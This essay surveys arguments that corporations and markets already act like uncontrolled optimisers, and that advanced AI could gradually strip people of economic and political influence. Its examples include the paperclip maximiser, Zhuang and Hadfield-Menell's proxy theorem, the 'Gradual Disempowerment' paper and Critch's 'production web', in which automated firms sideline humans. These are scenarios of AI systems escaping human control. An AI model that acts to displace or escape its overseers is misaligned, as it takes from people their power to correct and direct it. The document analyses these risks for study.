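# How market and corporate pressures could cost people their agency as AI advances

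## What companies and markets optimise for, and what human agency means

Economists, lawyers and artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers disagree about whether companies' pursuit of profit takes decisions away from people, and whether more capable AI would take away more. Some hold that corporations already behave like powerful machines that nobody fully controls. Others expect the problem to start once AI can do most paid work, because firms and governments would then no longer need people. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. A third group expects owners, customers and voters to stay in control. The debate draws on ideas from company law, economics and the theory of control.

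### How a company comes to pursue profit

Shareholders give a company money in return for a claim on its profit, which is what remains after it has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The shareholders of a large listed company rarely run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers. Shareholders who dislike the results can vote against the directors or, more easily, sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise new capital and cheaper for a buyer to take it over.

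Most companies also have limited liability. If such a company fails, its shareholders lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors cannot take their houses or savings. This lets people invest in hundreds of firms without watching any of them, which is a large part of how big companies raise money. Limited liability also caps shareholders' losses but not their gains, and gives them little reason to learn how a company earns its money. Someone whose pension fund holds shares in two thousand companies will usually look at the overall return.

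Boards try to align managers' interests with shareholders' by paying managers partly in shares, or in bonuses that depend on earnings. They do this because of what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent, cannot watch everything the agent does, and so pays for what it can observe. Pay targets like these and competition are the two sources of optimisation pressure, the push toward whatever scores higher on a measure such as profit.

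The law gives directors some room to pursue goals other than immediate profit. American courts generally don't second-guess decisions that directors make in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. A board can therefore raise wages or turn down a lucrative contract as long as it can connect the choice to the company's long-run interest, which it usually can. British directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, but must also consider employees, the community and the environment. Directors exceed their discretion when they openly disclaim profit. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the directors who controlled Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, after they adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's community-service culture. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company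 may not adopt a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders. Founders who want more latitude can set up a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

Managers often have a choice about what to pursue, but competition narrows it. Suppose ten firms make the same product, none of their managers care about profit, and two happen to find a cheaper method. Those two can cut prices or expand. Lenders prefer them, some rivals copy them, and the remaining firms shrink. After a few years, the cheaper method accounts for most of the output. This process is called selection. Firms or practices that earn more grow and the rest shrink, whatever anyone intends. Selection is weak where a company has a monopoly, patient owners or large cash reserves, and strong where profit margins are thin. It favours good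 things, such as cheaper bread, as readily as bad ones.

Market pressure can be slow to correct harmful choices. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for machine learning, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) cite Boeing, which made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors. Those choices cost Boeing heavily, but only after two of the aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

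### Proxies and what they leave out

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants, as clicks are for satisfaction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel within the day. The company counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the address, so a driver can scan a parcel, keep it and still have it counted. The paper also gives a real case, the American bank Wells Fargo, where staff created numerous fake accounts. Critics blamed the bank's heavy rewards for opening additional customer accounts.

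Both examples involve cheating, but a proxy can also do harm when everyone is honest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about this, using a model in which a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives an optimiser, called the robot, a goal that mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. More of any attribute is better, but resources are finite, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The robot raises its score for as long as it can, and attributes the goal omits don't count towards that score.

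Their example is a system that ranks posts for a website. The designer values advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and true value is the sum, A + B + C + D. The constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer asks the system to maximise A + B.

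Suppose the ranking starts with A and B at 2 each. That leaves room for C and D, diversity and well-being, at about 6.8 each, for a total of about 17.6. As the system shifts attention toward the measured pair, A and B, the total rises at first and peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The score is then 10 and can still grow, so the system continues until A and B reach about 7.1 and C and D fall to zero. By then the score has risen from 4 to 14.1, but the total has dropped to 14.1, below where it started. A designer who checked only while the total was still rising would have concluded that the measure worked.

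The general theorem has two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns and rising costs tend to ensure. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall a very long way. Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete goal will eventually push well-being below any given level, whatever method the optimiser uses, provided the floor under the neglected attribute is low enough. In the arithmetic above, no attribute can go below zero, so the damage is bounded. The theorem matters most for things that can get much worse, like health or the stability of the climate.

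A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an optimiser that is rewarded for reaching the right goal but also gets a small reward for an intermediate step. In the paper's main example, the policy with the best average score stays at the intermediate step permanently, because pursuing the real goal would mean a long period without reward. This suggests a parallel with companies, since profit is a means to other ends for most people who depend on them, but the paper's mathematics is about machines.

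Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. One is to keep every attribute the goal doesn't mention unchanged, which is difficult when the list is long and nobody knows all of it. Another is to let the person revise the goal at short intervals so that it always covers whatever matters most at the time. Their guarantee for this second remedy requires an optimiser that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and leaves people able to change the goal. Without the no-waste assumption, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the optimiser off immediately. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their work among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises.

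Markets differ from the model, which has one person and one machine. A firm faces customers who leave, staff who object and courts that fine it. Some laws also resemble the remedies: an emissions limit keeps an unpriced attribute roughly fixed, and a legislature that amends the limit is revising the goal. But nobody ever chose profit as a measure of human welfare, and nobody has the job of updating it. I think the theorem supports the conditional claim that hard optimisation of profit will damage what prices leave out unless someone protects it.

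 The theorem gives no estimate of how much damage real markets have done.

### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. A factory pays for coal and labour but not for the damage to its neighbours' lungs, so its goods are too cheap and it sells too many of them. Benefits can be missing from the price too, as when one person's vaccination protects others. Governments respond with taxes, permits and liability rules, all of which require someone to measure the harm. A loss of influence can also be an externality. When a buyer and a seller both gain from automating a decision, the people who used to have a say in it may lose influence, and the price doesn't reflect that loss. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that pricing every such harm would be enough. They argue that even if corporations absorbed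 the costs they now impose on others, the economy would still roughly maximise material wealth, which is only part of what people value.

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to stop people from using, so private buyers pay for too little of it. Street lighting is the standard example. Residents benefit whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay, and councils fund it through taxes. A published method for testing whether an AI system is safe is much like a public good, because every developer can use it and the one that paid for it gets only part of the benefit. Secrecy or a patent can let a company sell such knowledge, but fewer people then use it.

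### Agency and control

Human agency is people's ability, alone or together, to set goals and to change what happens to them and their institutions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users, defines it more narrowly as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. That definition suits a conversation between one user and one assistant, but it covers less well what people can only change jointly, through elections, unions or courts.

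Control is a closely related idea, but Chin and colleagues say that writers on "loss of control" to AI seldom define it. They define an entity as being in control if it can set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and can reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not reliably win. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. Suppose a town wants a clean river. The townspeople must be able to agree on that aim and revise it. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which here means water tests and officials who act on the results. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever the factory upstream does. Finally, the inspectors' goals must fit the town's. If they don't, the result is misalignment, which is a gap between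 what an AI system or an institution pursues and what the people it should serve want.

Control in this sense depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A driver who steals a loaded truck is in control of his own plans, while his employer has lost control of the delivery. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. Corporations count as entities too, and Chin and colleagues speak of a company "wanting" shareholder value without crediting it with a mind. One party can also lose control without another gaining it. For example, if many businesses rely on the same few AI suppliers and those suppliers fail together, all of the businesses lose control.

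Some social theorists, such as Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can disturb a political system but never control it. The reply is that shaping conditions so that they reliably lead to a desired outcome is a form of control, though an imperfect one. This seems right for economies, since a central bank can keep inflation near its target without setting shop prices.

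### Three kinds of loss

The phrase "loss of human agency" covers at least three different events.

An individual may lose choices, or the ability to make them well. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which experimenters gave people an AI assistant to work with, then withdrew it without warning. On fraction problems, these participants solved 57% of the test questions, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. People can lose agency in this way even if power in society is otherwise distributed as before.

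Most people may lose influence to a few. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes a scenario in which people delegate more and more decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies. Users' critical thinking decays, and the companies' owners gain influence. The survey classifies this as "loss of human agency and autonomy", together with individuals feeling disempowered, so a single risk rating covers both a personal loss and a transfer of power. In the transfer, humans still make the decisions, but fewer people make them.

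Everyone, including owners, may lose influence to automated systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but no longer have a meaningful say in where civilisation goes. It calls this loss permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore that influence. It measures the agency of humanity as a whole on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale doesn't specify how influence is divided among people, so a dictatorship of a few humans could in principle score well.

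When individuals lose agency, people may also lose collective influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models in practice, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win on efficiency while their output drifts from what their human members value, important work will drift from those values too, and people outside the teams will have fewer ways to correct it. This is a conjecture about competition, and the step from private habits to lost collective influence still needs separate evidence.

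Much of the disagreement about markets and AI arises because writers have different losses of agency in mind. A feed that narrows what someone reads is evidence about individuals' agency, but little evidence about whether humanity could still change course. A sound argument that shareholders will keep legal control of their machines would address the fear of rule by automated systems, but it would not reassure people who own no shares.

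## The view that corporations and markets already escape human control

The standard illustration of a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the whole planet to make them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Some critics of capitalism reply that people have already built such a machine, either the company or the market in which companies compete. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, an early post on the comparison from the blog Quiet Babylon, suggests that pursuing profit was for a long time close to improving people's lives but never identical to it, and that the difference began to matter once companies became powerful enough to reshape the world around them. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, likens expecting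 a corporation to act ethically to expecting a paperclip maximiser to stop before it has consumed the planet.

### Leggett's argument

Dominic Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* (2021), a poster for a conference on AI and ethics, gives the most systematic version of this view. Leggett treats a computer as anything that takes inputs, applies rules to them and produces outputs, whatever it is made of. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the nineteenth century, was entirely mechanical. A social arrangement can therefore compute too. In a market, the inputs are supply and demand, the calculation happens through offers and contracts between traders, and the output is an allocation of goods. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises, some drinkers switch to tea and farmers elsewhere plant more coffee, without anyone planning it. Leggett infers that the freedom people feel when they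 trade may be partly an illusion, because a market can sometimes reach the same outcome whatever any individual trader does. Most people also can't stay out of markets, because they need them for food and shelter.

Leggett then turns to markets for capital, which direct money to wherever it will earn the highest return. That return has to be reinvested, so the market has to expand. It can do so by extracting more resources, by innovating, or by putting a price on something that previously had none.

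Three mechanisms together make return on capital the goal of corporations. Because of limited liability, most shareholders care only about the return, and the companies with the highest returns attract the money to grow. According to Leggett, the law requires managers to put shareholder value first, so anyone in the company who argues for other priorities, including the chief executive, risks losing their position. Competition also favors the firms that are most ruthless about ignoring other outcomes, which acquire more capital and expand.

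Leggett compares the result with the drives that Bostrom expects a superintelligence to have, such as preserving itself, keeping its goal unchanged, improving its own thinking and acquiring resources. The corporate market coordinates activity on a scale that no person could plan. It constantly acquires raw materials and data, and has funded the growth in computing power that makes it faster. Attempts to give it a different goal fail, he argues, because money controls many of the channels through which information and ideology spread, and can also reward or punish politicians and activists. Governments do protect human welfare, very imperfectly, but politics is itself partly a market. Companies can buy rules that leave externalities out of prices, or divert parts of the state to their own ends. Computers that predict and manipulate behaviour then help companies hold down wages and influence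 politics further.

He concludes that this machine is "almost certainly" an existential threat, because ecosystems, human welfare and human life have value within it only where the return on capital requires them. That condition matters a good deal today because returns still depend on people who can work and customers who can pay.

Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. The claim that markets compute is easy to accept, but computing doesn't require a goal, as a pocket calculator shows. The goal has to come from selection. Whether the system can resist correction is an empirical question about politics, and the poster offers no examples. The novelist Charles Stross had offered several examples four years earlier.

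### Stross on slow machines and slow regulators

Stross (2017) told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that artificial intelligence arrived no later than 1844, when a British statute let anyone register a company for a fee. He calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". A company has goals of its own and can replace any employee, much as a body replaces its cells, and even a chief executive must leave if he damages the business.

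Stross looks at individual companies and industries, whereas Leggett looks at the market as a whole. Unlike Leggett, he treats revenue as a means to each company's overt goal, such as brewing beer or selling insurance. A company that fails to bring in money goes bust or is taken over by a rival, so companies with different purposes all pursue revenue. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different final goals to seek the same means. In his account, corporations are less single-minded than a paperclip maximiser because they have several agendas at once, including expansion and the wishes of whoever is currently in charge.

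Stross's main example is the car. He concedes that the car industry alone isn't much like a paperclip maximiser, but argues that together with oil, road building and accident insurance it forms a system that kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. Car companies also paid lobbyists to get the laws the industry needed, from rules against jaywalking to planning codes that suit drivers. Stross also cites Ernest Marples, the British transport minister who oversaw railway closures in the 1960s while he owned shares in a motorway builder.

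Regulators are supposed to keep such systems in check, but Stross describes two ways they fail. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the agency that oversees it. An agency that regulates complex technology has to recruit people who understand it, and most of them come from the industry. The other is delay. The European Union's rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites could already track visitors without cookies. Uber had operated for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

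Yet Stross also gives good evidence on the other side. Brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars still lacked crumple zones in the 1970s. He credits regulation with the improvement. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the recording of the same talk, he also mentions the bans on leaded petrol and on the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. All of these measures restricted profitable products in powerful industries. They only added constraints and left the pursuit of profit as it was, as a defender of Leggett could point out, but a public that can add a constraint whenever a harm becomes clear has considerable control over the outcome. The cases are much better evidence that correction is slow than that it is impossible.

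### Chiang on missing insight

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang published his version in the same month, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017). It starts from an example Elon Musk had used, in which an AI told to pick strawberries ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine could be clever enough to do this without considering whether it was a good idea. He then decided that such machines already exist and that "we just call them corporations". In his view, they lack insight, in the psychologist's sense of the ability to recognise one's own condition.

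Chiang acknowledges that companies have people in charge, who are presumably capable of insight, but he argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. It pushes them to replace their own idea of what is good with "whatever the market decides". Governments are supposed to supply the missing judgement through regulation. In 2017 Chiang considered the internet almost entirely unregulated and thought Google, Facebook and Amazon were escaping antitrust scrutiny because their dominance did not raise prices for consumers.

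He wants companies to recognise the consequences of what they do and to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it. He and Leggett differ most on this point. Criticism might cure the problem if it is a habit of mind in Silicon Valley, but if the cause is market selection, a company that reforms on its own will lose ground to companies that don't, and appeals to its conscience will work only where restraint costs little or competition is weak.

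Chiang also argues that superintelligence is so vague an idea that one could imagine a benevolent genie or a machine absorbed in pure mathematics as easily as a ruthless maximiser. Technologists imagine the maximiser, he says, because that is how their own companies behave. Their fears are probably sincere, but he sees no reason to think they reflect a real threat. In a later interview, quoted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. Stross, who in 2017 also saw little sign of human-like AI, instead treats the history of corporations as a guide to how software built for profit will behave. He gives the example of advertising. Each person has only 168 hours a week in which to look at advertisements, so an industry that maximises attention has to learn more and more about each viewer.

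### Where the comparison with superintelligence breaks down

Companies can do things that no individual can. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. Managers can divide both tasks into pieces small enough for one person. Extra staff help much less when a task can't be divided this way. For example, no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

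Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with games. A company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have hired a very strong player, but its thousands of other employees would not have improved much on that player's game, and the world champion would still have won. Garry Kasparov likewise beat "the World", a large group of opponents, in a game of chess. Designing an airliner, by contrast, can be divided among many people, and Boeing's best aircraft is far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. According to the article, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. It argues that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee, and often worse than their chief executive.

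If a company were a superintelligence, outsiders could not reliably spot its mistakes. In fact they often do, and the share price falls as soon as the company announces something foolish. Companies also do little to improve their own thinking. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on outcomes and the odds show what they collectively expect, possibly, according to Arbital, because the results embarrass overconfident managers. A company also cannot redesign its executives' brains, whereas a paperclip-maximising AI could rewrite its own algorithms, copy itself and think faster than anyone could react.

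The people inside a company also limit what it will do. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because she could go to prison for it, or because she has other concerns. If a company had a competitor's chief executive murdered, the firm might benefit, but the people who arranged it would bear most of the risk. Tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, as Arbital puts it, but their employees would still object to a plan that would kill them. Companies rarely act in a unified way against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders. They also face rivals, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public, all as intelligent as they are.

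These objections refute the claim that a single corporation is a superintelligence. They are weaker against Leggett, who proposes the market instead and counts rivalry among companies as part of how it works. Rivals can stop one company from taking over the world, but they don't stop an industry from moving in a direction that raises profit for all its members. However, no one plans on the market's behalf, so it can't anticipate a threat or hide its intentions. When regulation threatens, its members often want different things. If the car industry lobbies for roads, railway companies can lobby for track. Saying that the market "ensures its own survival" attributes to it a foresight that individual firms may have but the market as a whole lacks.

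### Whether the comparison makes fears of AI misplaced

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), accepting much of the comparison. He argues that capitalism optimises for money, evolution for reproductive fitness and politics for electability, and that none of them pursues the whole range of human values. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful offline friendships, in the sense that its employees know it, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A future superintelligence could likewise understand human values and still not pursue them.

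Alexander disagrees that fears of AI are therefore absurd. Stars and fusion power plants both run on fusion, yet nobody would conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. If anything, the shared mechanism makes the second case more plausible. Alexander also objects to Chiang's claim that technologists are projecting their own faults on to machines, since anyone can invent such a story about any belief. He traces the worry to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than to Silicon Valley's billionaires, and says the technology industry took it up later.

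Several readers defended Chiang in the comments, saying that his real subject was capitalism and that AI was only a way of looking at it. That fairly describes most of the essay, but Chiang also dismisses the threat from AI, mainly on the ground that superintelligence is a vague idea. Alexander's Slate Star Codex post shows only that this dismissal doesn't follow, and leaves the case that AI is dangerous to his other writing. According to Arbital, the fact that people have survived corporations doesn't show that superintelligence would be harmless, and anyone who calls corporations "the real danger" must first argue that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. The two worries are also compatible. One of Alexander's readers observed that companies pursuing money are the most likely to build very powerful AI, so anyone who fears such AI has a reason to care about those companies' incentives.

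### Does the law require managers to maximise profit?

Leggett's second mechanism depends on the claim that company law requires managers to put shareholder value first. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc.* (2014) appears to contradict this. Family-owned companies had objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives under their employees' health insurance, and one question was whether a for-profit company can exercise religion. The majority held that it can, and wrote that modern corporate law "does not require for-profit corporations to pursue profit at the expense ...". It gave the examples of a company that, with its owners' agreement, spends more on pollution control than the law requires or treats workers abroad better than local rules require.

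The companies in the case each belonged to a single family, and the Court thought it unlikely that the unrelated shareholders of a large listed company would agree to run it on shared religious beliefs. In a comment to the US health department, the economist Eric Rasmusen says that shareholder primacy, the doctrine that a company should serve its shareholders, requires managers to pursue whatever the shareholders want. He adds that for most companies and most decisions, shareholders want money.

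American company law is mostly state law, and a Delaware case is more relevant to listed companies. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sued its directors on behalf of shareholders like him who invest across the whole market. If a decision added $1 billion to Meta's value but took $3 billion off the value of other companies, an investor who owned 1% of all of them would gain $10 million and lose $30 million. McRitchie argued that directors must take such losses into account, because they owe duties to shareholders and prudent investors diversify. He alleged that Meta had instead maximised users' engagement in ways that made them less safe. He also pointed out that in 2021 the company cited $5 billion of spending on safety and spent $44 billion buying back its own shares.

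Laster (2024), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He assumed the factual allegations were true in order to decide the motion to dismiss, so the ruling is not evidence that they are. He held that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company, and have no duty to manage it for the good of the stockholders' other holdings or the economy. He remarked that the plaintiff had "rediscovered the concept of externalities". Founders who want directors to serve diversified investors can write that into the company's charter.

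Lawyers disagree a little about how much freedom this leaves directors. In *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2024), Orrick, which defended Meta's board, describes the duty as maximising the corporation's long-term value. Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta* stresses that long-term value can include a broad range of issues. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) raises the concern that the judge's broad wording casts doubt on boards' freedom to reduce externalities if they choose, which it considers equally settled.

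Leggett's premise is therefore too strong as a statement of law. Directors have wide discretion as long as they don't openly reject shareholder value, as Craigslist's directors did. But the law gives little help to anyone who wants a company to show restraint. Directors may consider harm to outsiders, but shareholders normally cannot make them do so, even when that harm reduces the value of the shareholders' other investments. A company can also fire an employee who argues for a less profitable course, even if no court requires it to. The pressure Leggett describes comes mostly from owners, lenders and bosses, and the law mostly leaves them free to apply it.

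Meta also fits poorly with the view that companies have escaped human control altogether. According to the judgment, Mark Zuckerberg owned only 13.6% of the company's equity but held a majority of the votes, because the shares reserved for insiders carry ten votes each. If Meta chose engagement over safety, as McRitchie alleged, Zuckerberg had the power to choose otherwise, and the influence that users lost went to him. Leggett could reply that, because of selection, the people who end up running companies that large tend to put growth first. That may be right, but the case doesn't test it.

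### Selection without a superintelligence

Selection among companies requires very little intelligence, just as evolution produced eyes and wings without any. Suppose that half of an industry's output comes from firms that cut corners and grow by 10% a year, and half from scrupulous firms that grow by 5%. After thirty years, the firms that cut corners produce about 80% of the output, even if no manager has changed their mind about cutting corners.

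Much of the evidence against corporate superintelligence therefore does not count against selection. Companies make foolish decisions and fail, but selection works partly through failure. Stross says a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20. A shorter life makes the individual company look less like a machine built to preserve itself. It may also mean that the market replaces unprofitable practices faster, although companies also leave the index for other reasons, such as mergers.

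By the same arithmetic, if a tax or a fine removes the corner-cutters' advantage of five percentage points, their share stops growing, and if customers will pay extra to buy from scrupulous firms, it shrinks. Selection favours only what is profitable under the current rules. But changing the rules can also be profitable, as Leggett rightly points out. Firms that profit from lobbying will grow, just like firms that find a cheaper method, and this can happen without a conspiracy or any intelligence in the market as a whole. How far firms can change the rules this way depends on whether voters, courts and competing industries resist, and the history of the car suggests that they often do, though late.

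They also get help from inside companies, which have needed people to carry out their decisions. Those people sometimes refuse, leak documents or worry about prison. Stross observes that companies relied entirely on human employees for their internal operations for their first century and a half, and that they are now automating those operations quickly.

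## The view that advanced AI would free markets from their need for people

Companies have always needed people to make and buy their products. This gives ordinary people power over companies that doesn't come from law, because workers can quit and customers can go elsewhere. Some AI researchers think this power is the main reason markets have served people as well as they have, and they expect it to weaken as machines become better and cheaper than people at most work. Leggett thinks the corporate market already works against human welfare, but these researchers think economies and governments serve people fairly well today and might stop doing so once they no longer need people.

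*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. It argues that large systems such as the economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but that nothing in the systems guarantees this. People keep the systems serving them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, because companies can use money to gain political influence and then use that influence to make more money. The paper concludes that if several systems stop serving people together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes,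 and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

People as a whole could lose influence in this way even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks and every owner has good reasons for using it.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two sources of alignment between institutions and what people want. Explicit alignment comes from what people do on purpose to steer an institution, which in an economy includes striking, boycotting, donating, and refusing to work for a company they disapprove of. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work and spending.

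The paper's example of implicit alignment is a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can buy one almost anywhere because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living. None of them has to care about her. She can pay for the coffee because somebody wants her work too. If machines did all their jobs and hers, the coffee might be cheaper to produce, but she would need another source of money.

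Consumer spending is about 70% of American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Payments for labour are about 60%, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. The economy therefore currently depends on people for much of its producing and most of its buying.

The figures don't show that consumption would collapse along with wages, because people also spend dividends, pensions and government benefits. If labour's share of income fell, more of the spending could come from people who own capital or receive public support. The main disagreement with those who expect owners and governments to stay in charge is over how much influence this spending would preserve, and for whom.

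Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that most people still have jobs because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move into more complex ones. A person using a calculator still has to know what to calculate and why, but AI could take over both the calculation and that judgment. Much of the argument depends on this forecast about technology. If a large amount of valuable work continues to need people, companies will still have to attract staff, and implicit alignment will weaken without disappearing.

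### Why companies would hand over the work

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on companies to adopt AI, one of which is competition. If AI makes faster and better decisions about investment and supplies, a company that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Here too, selection would favor companies that leave less to their staff.

AI is also easier to scale than human labor. A person needs years to become a good engineer, and nobody can copy her. A company with one capable AI system can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing and update them all at once. Investors looking for growth therefore have a reason to prefer companies that rely on machines.

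Regulation adds a third pressure, because it burdens employers more when they hire people than when they use software. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages and workplace safety, and pay social security contributions. Using AI systems brings few equivalent costs. If a worker and a machine did the same job equally well for the same basic cost, the contributions alone would make the machine cheaper. Of the four pressures, this is the easiest for a government to change, since it could tax automated work or reduce the taxes on human work.

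The last pressure can begin before AI is good enough to replace people. A company that expects to automate its junior lawyers in five years has less reason to train any now, and a student who expects the same has less reason to study law. Both may put their money into AI instead. Skilled people then become scarcer, which makes automation more attractive and can help the prediction come true.

Governments could slow this down by requiring human oversight or restricting what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more a company gains by evading it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

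### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence while becoming richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people direct an entire economy that produces 100 units a year. A century later, the economy produces 10,000 units and people direct 500 of them. They have five times as much as before, but their share of economic decisions has fallen from 100% to 5%. The rest of the output might go to computing projects whose purpose no human understands.

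The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped artists produce more elaborate traditional work and reach a wider audience, yet these cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich overall. Machines might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might find it more profitable to serve machines and stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need. Some goods could still be very cheap, so a person might have plenty of entertainment but find food hard to afford.

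The shift from markets that need people to markets that don't is probably the least certain part of the argument. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, described how it might happen in an August 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects services and most goods to become much cheaper at first, and people may then live comfortably beside a growing machine economy for a long time. He sees the danger coming later, after the economy has doubled so many times that land or power runs short. A family living on an acre might then look "criminally decadent" if the same resources could support millions of digital minds.

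Duvenaud doesn't claim this has to happen. He told Wiblin that the economy might keep respecting people's property, that keeping humans alive would be very cheap, and that he has no conclusive argument that people couldn't collect a small rent forever. Kulveit and colleagues would still count that outcome as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources toward ends it had chosen. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and safety might find it acceptable.

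The early stages might also be hard to recognise. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, based on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before machines can do every task. If that is right, neither rising pay nor rapid growth would show that people were keeping their influence. This also makes the theory harder to test, because good economic news is consistent with the theory being either true or false. A better test would be to measure who makes the decisions. The paper proposes tracking how many major corporate decisions come mainly from AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

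### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had told a more detailed story of this kind four years earlier. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes futures in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is responsible. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors use AI, not just one.

In the main version, several technology companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct staff without their involvement and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives. Firms that don't adopt it start to lose business.

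In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms can negotiate and close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, construction, property and utilities join with robot-run factories that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can operate with no input from outside firms. One company in the web develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human employees have left with generous retirement packages.

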